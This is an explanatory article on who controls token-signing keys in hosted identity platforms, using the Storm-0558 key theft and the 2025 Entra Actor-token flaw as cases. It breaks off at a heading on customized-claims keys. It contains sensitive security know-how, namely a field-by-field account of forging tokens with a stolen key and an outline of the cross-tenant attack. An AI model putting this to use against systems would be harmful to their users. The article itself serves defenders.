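# Who holds the token-signing keys in hosted identity platforms: the provider or the customer

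## How a signing key grants access, and what controlling it means

A hosted identity platform is an online service that signs people and programs in to an organization's other systems. Examples include Microsoft Entra ID, Okta and a platform run by Google. Each company that subscribes gets a tenant, a separate area of the platform where it lists its employees and software. When an employee opens an application, the platform checks the employee's password and whatever else the company requires. It then issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is or what the user may access. The application checks the token's signature and lets the user in without seeing the password.

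The platform is the identity provider, and the application is the relying party, since it relies on the provider's tokens. The provider signs tokens with a private key, the signing key. A matching public key, the verification key, lets anyone check a signature but not make one. Anyone who can use the signing key can therefore make a token for any user, and the applications that trust the key will accept it. Customers may reasonably ask whether they or the vendor should have that key. "Having" a key covers several powers, and a customer can have some of them without the others.

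### One sign-in, from request to access

Suppose an employee named Dana opens her company's payroll application. The application and the identity provider both follow OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next. The application sends Dana's browser to the provider with a request that contains the application's registered identifier, the address to return to and often a nonce, a random string that ties the answer to that request. The provider authenticates Dana by asking for her password and, if the company requires a second factor, a one-time code from her phone. Once she passes, the provider sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code. The application exchanges that code for a token over its own direct connection to the provider.

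What comes back looks like a long run of random characters. It is a JSON Web Token, a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specified. A signed token of this kind has three parts with periods between them: a header, a set of claims and the signature. The header and claims are plain text in a web-safe encoding, so anyone who obtains the token can read them. Dana's might decode to this:

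```
Header
{ "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-7" }

Claims
{
  "iss": "https://login.idp.example",
  "sub": "u-48213",
  "aud": "payroll-app",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "auth_time": 1796461195,
  "nonce": "q7Xd2mVt",
  "amr": ["pwd", "otp"]
}
```

The header gives the signature algorithm and the name of the key. In the claims, "iss" is the issuer, "sub" is the subject (Dana's permanent identifier at this provider) and "aud" is the audience, the application the token is for. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider issued this token at 9:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, and it expires an hour later. Dana logged in five seconds before the provider issued it. The "amr" field lists the methods she used, a password and a one-time code.

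The provider signs a token by computing a fingerprint of its header and claims together, then transforming that fingerprint with the signing key. If even one character of the claims changes, the signature no longer matches, so Dana cannot pass herself off as the head of payroll by editing her own token.

To check any of this, the application needs the verification key, which it usually downloads from the provider. Microsoft lists its current keys in a discovery document, a file at a fixed web address, and replaces them from time to time on no set schedule, or immediately in an emergency. The list always has more than one valid key, and Microsoft tells developers to be ready to accept any of them. It recommends that applications check for updates every 24 hours, and also refresh immediately when a token arrives that none of their stored keys can verify, though no more than once every five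 minutes. Some applications instead have a key written into their code or settings, which someone has to change by hand.

Once the application has the key, it checks the token. The issuer must exactly match the provider the application expects. The audience must include the application itself, which stops one application from using a token Dana gave it to get into another. The signature must verify under one of that issuer's keys, with an algorithm the application accepts. The token must not have expired, and if the application sent a nonce, the token must contain the same one. If the token passes, the payroll application starts a session for Dana and treats later requests from her browser as hers.

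### What a forger can write

Anyone else who had the signing key could forge a token that passes all of these checks, because none of them involves Dana, her phone or her password. The application only compares text in the token with values it already has and verifies the signature.

| Field | What the forger writes |
|---|---|
| alg, kid | The algorithm and name that belong to the stolen key, so that the application picks the matching verification key |
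| iss | The provider's address, which is public |
| sub | The identifier of any user, including an administrator |
| aud | The identifier of whichever application the forger wants to enter |
| iat, exp | The present time, and an expiry as late as the application will tolerate |
| auth_time | A moment ago |
| nonce | The value from a sign-in that the forger has just started |
| amr | Password and one-time code, though nobody entered either |

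The last row shows why a second factor doesn't help. The payroll application's only evidence of Dana's one-time code is a word in a field, and the forger can write the same word. Changing her password doesn't help either, because the forger bypasses the page that asks for it. If the forger signs with a stolen copy of the key, the provider's sign-in log has no entry, because no sign-in took place.

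The weakness is part of the design, and careful configuration at the application does not remove it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's rules for federal agencies, states that the relying party takes no part in the authentication and so must rely on the provider to tell it how strong the authentication was. At the highest level of assurance, the guidelines address a compromised provider by having the user prove control of a further authenticator directly to the relying party, such as a hardware key that the application has already tied to the account. This stops a forger who has only the signing key, but it requires the relying party to run its own authentication step, which is much of what it was trying to avoid by using an identity provider.

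A forger still has to know the victim's identifier. Some providers give each application a different identifier for the same person, and Sakimura and colleagues require that nobody but the provider be able to reverse it. A forger therefore has no practical way to guess it, but an intruder who has already read an application's user table can find it there. The nonce is a weaker obstacle. It travels through the browser in the opening request, so a forger who starts a sign-in from their own browser can read it.

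How the token arrives matters more. When the application fetches the token itself over a direct connection, as in Dana's sign-in, a forger has no obvious way to insert a false one. Sakimura and colleagues' standard even lets the application skip the signature check then and rely on TLS, which encrypts the connection and proves which server is at the other end. The signing key alone would not get a forger into Dana's payroll application by that route. But the standard also has sign-in sequences in which the browser delivers the token, and there the application must check the signature. Programming interfaces are exposed too, and a stolen key is most useful against them. A program that wants to read a mailbox or a file store typically presents an access token with its request, and Microsoft has developers of such interfaces validate incoming tokens against the published keys. These are usually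 bearer tokens, so whoever presents one gets the access.

In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key in this way. LevelBlue's *Storm-0558 and the Dangers of Cross-Tenant Token Forgery* concludes from the attack that many customers had been depending on a single set of keys.

### Four powers over a key

Controlling a signing key involves at least four powers, which can each belong to different people: holding or copying the key, causing it to sign, revoking it, and deciding which keys a relying party accepts.

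People usually take control of a signing key to mean holding or copying it. Anyone with a copy can sign on any computer, at any time, offline and without leaving a record at the provider, and nobody can take the copy back. The standard defense is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates a key and uses it internally without releasing it. *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), a guide from the US agencies NSA and CISA, recommends HSMs for sensitive keys because they leave less to attack than the alternatives. It also lists ways the HSM label can mislead. Some services use the HSM only for a wrapping key, which encrypts other keys, so those other keys may be used outside it. Customers may share a device with only the provider's software separating them, or they may have separate partitions, from which another customer might still extract keys through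 a side channel. A dedicated device avoids sharing, but the customer must know how to run it.

An intruder can use a signing key without copying it. An HSM signs what an authorized caller sends, and it cannot check whether Dana typed her password, because the sign-in software handles that step. An intruder who takes over that software can request a signature on a false token, and the signature will be as valid as any other. The HSM still helps, because the intruder can no longer sign tokens once removed from the system, and each signing request can be logged. But tokens already issued keep working until they expire, and the intruder chose the expiry. HSMs therefore prevent theft of the key but do little to prevent its misuse in place, so a vendor's statement that its signing keys "never leave the HSM" covers only copying.

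Revoking a signing key takes two separate steps, and it is easy to think one is enough. Disabling or deleting the key stops it from signing, but does not affect tokens it has already signed or a stolen copy of the key. Withdrawing the verification key makes relying parties reject signatures made with the signing key, including forgeries, but only once each application updates its stored keys. An application that follows Microsoft's advice and checks once a day could go on accepting forged tokens for most of a day after the withdrawal. The immediate refresh does not help, because it starts when a token fails to verify, and a forged token still verifies against the old stored key. One older Microsoft template updates its keys only when the web server restarts the application, by default every 29 hours. An application with the key written into its code will accept forgeries until somebody edits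 the code.

Whoever configures a relying party has the power to decide which keys it accepts. This power limits the other three but gets the least attention, so it is discussed separately below.

### Four ways to divide the powers

Cloud vendors offer several arrangements for keys in general, and NSA and CISA place them on a spectrum, from keys that the provider creates and manages by itself to keys that stay entirely outside its cloud. Four positions on that spectrum matter for signing. A provider-held key is one that the vendor generates, stores and uses. An imported key is one that the customer generates and hands over, so that the provider has a usable copy. A customer-managed key sits in a cloud key service on the provider's hardware, while the customer sets its permissions, reads its logs and can delete it. A customer-held key stays in equipment that the customer runs, and the provider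 has to ask that equipment for each signature. (NSA and CISA count imported keys as a kind of customer-managed key. For signing it pays to keep the two apart, since an import leaves a second copy in the world.)

The table assumes that the platform still runs the sign-in and publishes the verification keys, as hosted platforms normally do.

| Arrangement | Hold or copy | Cause to sign | Revoke | Decide what relying parties accept |
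|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | Provider | Provider | Provider | Operator of the relying party |
| Imported | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | Provider; the customer can destroy only its own copy | Operator of the relying party |
| Customer-managed | Provider's hardware holds it; with an HSM, neither side can easily copy it | Customer, and the provider's service while the customer permits it | Customer can stop new signatures; provider withdraws the verification key | Operator of the relying party |
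| Customer-held | Customer | Customer, and the provider by asking the customer's system | Customer can stop new signatures; provider withdraws the verification key | Operator of the relying party |

Importing a key seems to be the worst trade-off here. The customer knows how the key was generated and may be able to use it elsewhere, but the provider can still sign anything with it. An attacker can also now steal the key from two places instead of one.

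A customer-managed key lets the customer turn the key off and check a log for signatures that match no sign-in. However, the provider's own software enforces the permissions and writes the log. NSA and CISA say more generally that a customer can expect only limited assurance when the cryptographic equipment is entirely under the provider's control. This arrangement helps a good deal against an intruder who gets into the identity service but not the key service, but much less if the concern is the provider as a whole.

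Even a customer who holds the key does not control who gets in, because the provider still checks Dana's password, writes the claims and sends them to the customer for signature. As with the HSM, a compromised provider can send false claims, and the customer's equipment will sign them unless it can independently verify that Dana was there. Holding the key is still useful because the customer can count, delay or refuse signing requests and be certain that the provider has no copy of the key.

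### Signing keys and encryption keys

Much of the confusion about customer control comes from encryption, where customer control is an older idea and works better. An encryption key makes stored data unreadable to anyone without the decryption key. A signing key lets a relying party tell who made a statement, but it doesn't hide the statement, as the readable claims in Dana's token show.

A thief with a signing key can create new permissions for any user at every relying party that accepts the key, whereas a thief with a decryption key can read only the data encrypted under it, and must obtain that data separately. NSA and CISA note that once a customer deletes an encryption key, nobody can decrypt the data under it, and that cloud services use this to erase data, although the provider may guarantee the key's own destruction only after several months. In principle, a customer who falls out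 with a vendor can therefore destroy the key and leave the vendor with unreadable data. Deleting a signing key only stops whoever deleted it from issuing new tokens with it. Existing tokens and stolen copies of the key keep working until the verification key is removed.

In cloud marketing, "bring your own key" usually refers to encryption. The customer generates a key and imports it into the provider's key service, and the provider uses it to encrypt the customer's files or database. An identity platform can offer this for the user records it stores while signing every token with its own key. The customer can then truthfully tell an auditor that it brought its own key, yet have no control over who can impersonate its staff. Cloud key services can also sign, so the label can be accurate for signing too, but a buyer has to find out whether the platform will use the customer's key for its tokens.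 For software delivered as a service, NSA and CISA assume instead that the customer protects the private keys on its own side and the provider must manage the one on the server.

Some tokens use symmetric cryptography, in which a single secret both makes and checks the signature. Sakimura and colleagues allow this, using the secret that the application shares with the provider as the key. Because any application that can check such a token can also forge one, Temoshok and colleagues require every symmetric key to be unique to one pair of parties. A leaked key then exposes a single application rather than the whole tenant.

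### Why the relying party has the last word

A signature proves that somebody used a particular key, but not that the key was the right one. Whoever runs the relying party has to decide which keys to trust, either deliberately or by accepting a default.

The standards are designed to let the application that receives a token decide which keys to trust. If the application trusted any key enclosed in a token, a forger could make a new key pair, sign with one key and enclose the other, and the signature would check out. Sakimura and colleagues therefore discourage tokens that carry keys or links to keys, and have the two sides agree on the keys in advance. Jones and colleagues add that the signing key will typically need to be verifiably under the control of the party the token names as its issuer. They also let the application choose which algorithms to accept, and their format includes an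 option called "none" for tokens with no signature. An application that accepts "none" from any caller lets anyone forge tokens, regardless of who holds the signing key or how good the HSM is.

Most operators configure the address of a provider they trust, and their software downloads whatever keys are published there. This lets the provider replace a key in an emergency across thousands of applications without anyone editing them. It also means that whoever controls the address decides which keys those applications trust from day to day. An intruder who can add a key to the published list can sign tokens with that key instead of stealing an existing one.

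A customer's control depends on who runs the application that accepts the token. If Dana's company runs the payroll server, its engineers decide which issuer the server trusts. They can point it at an identity provider on their own premises, refuse tokens from the hosted platform, or require a second proof before anyone changes a bank account number. If the relying party is the vendor's own mail or storage service, the vendor decides, and the customer has only the options the vendor has built. Some vendors let a customer's own identity system authenticate its users, but the vendor's service typically then issues another token signed with the vendor's key, and the mail or storage service checks that token.

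Adding a key also leaves the others in place. A relying party that accepts five keys will admit a forger who has any one of them. Even if a customer generates its own signing key and keeps it in an HSM on its premises, an attacker who steals the provider's key can still get in if the application also accepts tokens signed with that key.

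## Storm-0558: a stolen Microsoft key and the repairs that followed

In May 2023, intruders had a stolen Microsoft signing key that was wrongly accepted by Exchange Online, the mail service Microsoft runs for businesses and governments. They used it to read mail at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators tie it to the Chinese government.

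The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. The Board, a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. Few cases test provider custody so directly, because Microsoft's customers had none of the four powers over the key. Microsoft had all four, since it also ran the mail service that accepted the key.

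### A key from 2016

Microsoft runs two identity systems. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, signs in consumers with personal accounts such as Hotmail. The newer one, Entra ID, signs in the staff of organizations. Each has its own signing keys, and a token signed with a consumer key should give access only to consumer mailboxes. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and intended to retire in March 2021.

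The 2016 key was still valid more than two years after its planned retirement because Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys. Staff had replaced them by hand, and not often, while Entra replaced its keys automatically. Microsoft stopped the manual replacements after a major cloud outage in 2021, which it linked to that process. It planned to automate the consumer system as it had Entra but had not done so by 2023, and it had no alert to warn anyone that a key in use was getting old.

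The stolen key should have worked only for personal accounts, but the intruders also used it to get into business mail. Customers had asked for a single web address where software could find the verification keys for both the consumer and business systems, and Microsoft provided one. But it did not adequately update the code libraries that its own teams and its partners used to check tokens, so some applications, including Exchange Online, accepted any key on the combined list for either kind of account. Exchange Online would therefore accept a forged token that named a State Department employee but was signed with the consumer key. Microsoft does not know when the intruders discovered this and guesses that they found it by trial and error.

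The Board found that the key and the validation error together gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The key could also have worked on other Microsoft and third-party applications that accepted consumer accounts by design or failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft is confident from its logs that the intruders used the key only to access email. It also believes that they kept the operation small to avoid detection, so the figure of 22 organizations reflects their choice of targets and is a poor measure of the key's reach.

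Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and of Congressman Don Bacon, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The intrusion came just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing, and some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing for it. The first known access was on May 15, but there may have been earlier access that can no longer be detected, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

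### Who noticed, and what the others could have done

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department's security staff saw odd activity in its mail systems on June 15, and the next day a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. Over three years the staff had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mailboxes and how, and the rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes, to flag departures from that pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and these alerts could have been false too, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

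Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, the usual ways into a mailbox. On its early advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Only on June 26 did Microsoft find that the intruders were presenting tokens its identity system had never issued. (The Board also has Microsoft invalidating the stolen key on June 24, and does not explain how that came first.)

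Microsoft withdrew the key and cleared related data stored in downstream systems. Because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with the key, any token that bore its signature was a forgery, and the intruders' continued attempts to use the key helped Microsoft trace what they had reached.

Other victims were in a much worse position than the State Department because MailItemsAccessed logs came only with a premium license, which few if any of them had bought. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft at first told it that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but later produced logs that showed access from June 6. Commerce could not search the MailItemsAccessed logs itself, because Microsoft had not collected them for customers without the license and could only start collecting them from then on. The British victims had the same problem.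 The US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduced all of the attack except the forgery, which required the key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving MailItemsAccessed entries.

A customer could have detected the attack by paying for the log and analyzing it, which took a lot of work. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail and that a small one would struggle to. It recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

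Customers had almost no way to prevent the attack, short of keeping their sensitive mail somewhere else. Strong passwords and second factors did not protect against a forged token, and customers could not make Exchange Online stop accepting consumer keys. As long as it accepted them, holding their own signing key would not have helped either. Microsoft's only advice to Bacon was an email recommending that he change his password. He thought the message looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed his password directly. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong.

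### An unexplained theft

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to them. The hypotheses included an insider who copied the key when it was made and a quantum computer capable of breaking the cryptography. Nine months later the investigation was still open.

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft wrote that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the system's memory. A software fault had left the key in the snapshot, which staff then moved to a debugging system on the corporate network. Storm-0558 had broken into the account of an engineer with access to that system. Microsoft admitted that it had no log of the theft itself but called this the most probable explanation.

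Soon afterwards Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, and seems right. Customers who believe that the provider has found the flaw will assume that it has also fixed it. Microsoft had not found the flaw, and the Board considered it unresolved whether the intruders had taken other keys.

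Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the engineer's device was already compromised by then. The group searched for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft links this intrusion to the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the signing environment and that the group found it in the debugging system. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) describes the repairs as aimed at "attack vectors that we suspect the actor used". If that suspicion is wrong, the repairs may have missed the route the group took.

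### What other providers did differently

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other large providers already had defenses that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its identity system after intruders broke into the company in 2009, in a campaign that it links to the same group. Where it can, Google uses stateful tokens. It records each token's unique identifier in a database when it issues the token, then checks for that record when the token is used. A forged token fails even with a valid signature because it has no record. This is about the best defense against a stolen key, but it works only if the service receiving the token can consult the provider's records. The Board therefore says that stateful tokens cannot protect outside companies' applications that rely on the provider for sign-in.

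Amazon and Oracle limit what any one key can do. Amazon Web Services derives narrow signing keys from credentials unique to each user or role, and each signature authorizes only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer's tenancy to have its own key pair, which signs every request. Stealing one of these keys would not give a thief access to every customer's account.

The Board turned such practices into eight recommended mechanisms. Besides stateful tokens, they include automatic (perhaps monthly) key replacement, a separate key for each customer, isolated key storage, and a shared code library so that every service checks tokens in the same way. They also include hiding proprietary data in genuine tokens, so that a forgery without it raises an alarm. The Board judged that each mechanism would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. None of them gives customers custody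 of the provider's token-signing keys, because the provider can still hold the key even when each customer has a separate one.

The Board also wanted providers to log all access to signing keys, and to keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For a key like the one from 2016, that would have meant many years of records, but Microsoft had too few to determine even when the key was stolen.

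### What Microsoft has changed

By July 3, 2023, Microsoft had corrected the validation error and replaced its other signing keys with new ones from the Entra side, which it considered safer. The larger redesign came with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program announced that November. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to move the signing keys into HSMs and confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a running program's memory.

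Virtualization Review's *A Look at Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* (2024) explains that no person is involved in creating or distributing keys, so nobody can bribe or threaten an engineer into copying one. Each key lasts 30 days, which Microsoft's director of identity security described as a compromise between security and performance. Monitoring looks for anomalies such as the use of a key past its expiry date, as Storm-0558 did with the 2016 key. HSMs store the keys but are poorly suited to a system as distributed as Entra, so Microsoft uses confidential computing for operations with the keys. If the article is right, signing takes place outside the HSM, in encrypted memory, and the term "HSM" describes only part of the protection. The encrypted memory would also prevent a key from leaking through a crash dump.

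Microsoft has since reported on the work about twice a year.

| Report | Signing keys and signing service | Share of Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications that its standard library checks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | HSM service generates, stores and automatically replaces the keys of both systems, in the public and US government clouds | Over 73% |
| April 2025 | Consumer signing service now on confidential virtual machines; Entra's move under way | 90% |
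| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra's signing machines moved | Over 94% |
| July 2026 | No figure in the summary | No figure in the summary |

The last column relates to the validation error that allowed a consumer key to be used to access business email. A service that checks tokens with its own code can repeat Exchange Online's mistake, and the figures do not cover the many outside applications that accept Entra tokens.

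Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) also describes forgery detection that uses proprietary data in tokens, as the Board recommended, though few services had it then. Microsoft had begun to keep identity security logs for two years, long enough to cover the whole life of the current keys. By November 2025, Microsoft reported stateful validation with "high coverage for critical tokens", but gave no percentage. Stateful validation is a real change because it is the only measure here that would stop a thief who already had a valid key.

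The current status is less clear. The summary page of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress, but it does not show which group includes the protection of signing keys. The accompanying post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%, but that figure concerns secrets that could let an intruder cross from one environment to another. Neither page has a number for token-signing keys. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a set of conference slides by the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, puts the "XKMS Token Signing Service" at 100% on confidential computing. This may well mean that the remaining 5% of the Entra migration is complete, but the slide does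 not mention Entra.

### Which of these statements an outsider can check

Of the repairs, key replacement is the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone can download the published list of verification keys every day and record when each key appears and disappears. If Microsoft replaces its keys every 30 days or so, the changes should appear in the list. The same method would probably have worked before the intrusion, because the combined list showed the active keys of both systems. Anyone keeping copies should have seen the 2016 key there year after year. The list does not show whether an application still stores and accepts an old key.

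Nobody outside Microsoft can verify that the keys are in HSMs, because a signature made with a key from an HSM looks the same as one made with a key from an ordinary file. The percentages for the standard library are Microsoft's own counts of its traffic. When the 2024 report came out, Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, praised some of the organizational changes but found the report short on details, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*.

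Customers could in principle verify more about a service that runs in confidential virtual machines, because the hardware can produce signed evidence of the software it is running. Russinovich's slides describe Microsoft Signing Transparency, a public ledger where Microsoft registers the code of its confidential services and customers can audit it at any time. If the token-signing service were in that ledger, customers could check part of what they now take on trust, but the slides do not show that it is.

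The public can partly check some of the other commitments. In 2024 Microsoft promised to publish a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. It published 53 such entries between January and November 2025, but the public can't count any flaws Microsoft left out. For the remaining commitments, the Board proposed that CISA check every year which of the recommended practices the major providers follow, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer. The Board also asked for better federal standards on cloud identity, and in September 2026 NIST and CISA issued guidance on token signing keys.

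### A flaw that needed no stolen key

According to Virtualization Review in January 2024, the redesign would prevent a repeat of Storm-0558, but the identity platform might have other weaknesses. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found one in July 2025. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how he could have taken control of almost any organization's Entra tenant from his own test tenant.

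The flaw involved Actor tokens, which are undocumented tokens that Microsoft's services use among themselves. When Exchange needs something from another service on behalf of a user, it obtains an Actor token signed by Entra and encloses it in a second, unsigned token that names the user. The receiving service is supposed to trust the outer token because it contains the signed one. An old programming interface for managing Entra tenants accepted the combination without properly checking that both tokens concerned the same tenant. Mollema could therefore use an Actor token for his own tenant to act as a user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator, who can change anything there.

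Every signature in this attack was genuine, so the attack would have worked even if Microsoft's key had been a day old, never copied, and stored in a perfect HSM.

Customers could do even less to detect or block misuse than in 2023. Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, an organization's rules on who may sign in, from where and on what device. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Neither issuing one nor reading a tenant's data through the old interface created a log entry. Changes to a tenant usually did, but the entry looked like the work of a real administrator unless the reader knew what to look for.

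Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. On August 6, Microsoft added restrictions on who could request Actor tokens for that interface. It published a notice on September 4 as CVE-2025-55241, and Mollema published his account on September 17. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public catalog entry, has the maximum severity score of 10. In its notice, Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek criticized this statement for hiding how serious the flaw had been. The advice was correct, though, because Microsoft had already repaired the only system that needed it.

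Microsoft says nobody abused the flaw. BornCity's *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants* (2025) reports that the September notice recorded no exploitation, and Mollema writes that Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry. CISA's addition to the catalog entry likewise lists only a proof of concept. Microsoft is probably right, but customers can confirm only part of its claim. Mollema published a search that finds suspicious changes in a tenant's audit log. If somebody only read data, the customer has nothing to search, and Microsoft has not explained how completely its telemetry covered such reading.

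Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) points out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. The initiative's work on token checking might have exposed it, though moving keys into HSMs could not have. In April 2025, Microsoft's standard library was checking 90% of Entra tokens for its own applications. An interface this old would probably fall in the other 10%, but neither Microsoft nor Mollema has confirmed that it did.

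Holding its own signing key would, by itself, have changed little for a customer of Microsoft's mail service in either case. In 2023 the service accepted a key from the wrong system, and in 2025 an interface accepted a token from the wrong tenant. Both were errors by a relying party that Microsoft ran. If every tenant had held its own signing key in 2025, Mollema would still have had the key to his own tenant. The interface could have stopped him only by checking that the key matched the tenant he was asking about, which is much like the check it was missing.

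Theft of a key is still harder to recover from than a flaw like Mollema's. Mollema reported the flaw the day he found it, and Microsoft fixed it everywhere in three days. An intelligence service had the 2016 key for an unknown period, possibly since 2021, and could sign tokens with it on its own computers until someone at the State Department followed up an ambiguous alert. Preventing intruders from copying keys matters a great deal, but customer custody does not guarantee it, since intruders have also stolen signing keys from customers' own servers.

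In these two cases, separating keys has a better record than relying on custody of them. Mollema thought it unlikely that his attack could have crossed from the public cloud into Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately for particular countries, because those have their own signing keys, but he had no access to a national cloud to test this. A service without another cloud's verification keys cannot accept that cloud's tokens by mistake, even if its tenant check is faulty. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had divided many types of signing key more finely, but its summary does not show whether any keys are now separated by customer.

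## Microsoft Entra ID: keys a customer can supply and keys it cannot

Entra gives some applications their own signing key, and in a few cases the customer can supply that key. A company can supply keys for individual applications that use SAML, an older sign-in standard, and for individual applications whose tokens the company has customized. It can also supply keys to Azure AD B2C, a separate Microsoft product that signs in people outside the company, such as shoppers. In each case, the company has to give Microsoft a usable copy of the key. Microsoft documents no way for a customer to supply a key for signing tokens that Microsoft's own mail, storage or directory services will accept.

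| Key | Who generates it | Who has a usable copy | Where it works | What the customer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's services, and applications that use Entra's ordinary tokens | Nothing, except by reconfiguring its own applications |
| SAML certificate from Entra | Microsoft, for the customer | Microsoft | One application | Can replace it, in Entra and at the application |
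| Imported SAML certificate | Customer | Microsoft and customer | Each application the customer imported it for | Can replace it, in Entra and at the application |
| Key for customized claims | Customer | Microsoft and customer | One application, which must download its own key list | Can replace it in Entra; the application must then refresh its list |
| B2C policy key, generated | Microsoft, for the customer | Microsoft | Applications that use the customer's B2C policy | Can disable or replace it |
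| B2C policy key, uploaded | Customer | Microsoft and customer | Applications that use the customer's B2C policy | Can disable or replace it |

Customers can supply a signing key to Entra ID only by importing it. Microsoft's instructions include no option for Entra to request each signature from the customer's own hardware or from a key service whose permissions the customer sets.

### Platform keys

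By default, Dana's payroll application would receive tokens signed with a platform key, one of a set that Microsoft generates and uses across tenants. Microsoft has rebuilt its protection of these keys since Storm-0558, but customers still don't receive a copy or decide when the keys change.

A single platform key can sign for many organizations. For applications that accept users from any tenant, Microsoft publishes a combined list of keys, each with an issuer. In its sample list, two of the three keys have an issuer with a blank for the tenant identifier, so either key can sign for any organization. The third key's issuer is the tenant that contains all personal Microsoft accounts, and the key is valid only for tokens from that tenant. An application that uses the list must fill in any blank with the tenant identifier from the token and then check that the result matches the token's issuer,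 which would have stopped the Storm-0558 forgeries.

Microsoft now advises developers to download and store keys separately for each tenant, because keys that tenants share today could become distinct later. This advice at least prepares applications for the separate key per customer that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended. Microsoft gives no date for such a change, and it would still hold all the signing keys.

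Microsoft has provided commands that let administrators select which of its current keys signs tokens for a particular application. They are mainly for testing whether the application still works when the key changes, or for keeping it on a known key while someone updates it by hand. Administrators cannot use them to add a key.

If a customer suspects that somebody has stolen a platform key, it can reconfigure its own applications to refuse the key, but only Microsoft can remove the key from the published list. In its newer guidance, Microsoft advises applications to refresh the list every hour and store each key for 24 hours, which it says helps them respond quickly when a key disappears from the list. However, a refresh in Microsoft's sample procedure only adds new keys and extends the life of those still listed. It does not delete stored keys that are no longer on the list. An application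 that follows the sample exactly would accept a withdrawn key for up to 24 hours after the last refresh that found it.

### SAML certificates

Many business applications, including Salesforce and Workday, can sign users in through the SAML standard. By default, Microsoft signs SAML tokens with a private key that matches a unique certificate generated by Entra. The certificate is a file that combines the public key with a name and an expiry date. Administrators often use "certificate" to mean the private key as well, although anyone may have the certificate and only the signer should have the private key.

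An administrator downloads the public part from Entra and gives it to the application to check tokens with. In Semperis' interview *Don't Fall Victim to Silver SAML*, Eric Woodruff, a researcher at the security company, says that nobody can export the private key from Entra. So Microsoft holds the key, but a thief who obtained the one for Dana's company's Salesforce account could not use it to get into Workday or another company's Salesforce account. A stolen platform key should not work at either application, as long as each trusts only the certificate it was given.

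Entra also lets the customer import a certificate with its private key. According to Petri's *Silver SAML*, Global Administrators, Cloud Application Administrators and anyone with delegated ownership of the application can do this. Entra then signs with the imported key, while the original remains wherever the customer generated it.

Revocation works the same way for both kinds of key, and it takes manual work. When a web server's certificate leaks, the authority that issued it can revoke it, and browsers can then reject it. Woodruff points out that this doesn't help with SAML. An administrator has set up the trust directly between Entra and one application, so an administrator has to replace the certificate at both ends, usually by hand. If it were changed only in Entra, the application would reject Entra's new tokens and lock out employees, but it would still accept tokens from a thief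 with the old key. Many organizations have hundreds of applications that use SAML, so a company that had imported the same certificate everywhere could have to replace it hundreds of times.

### Keys for customized claims

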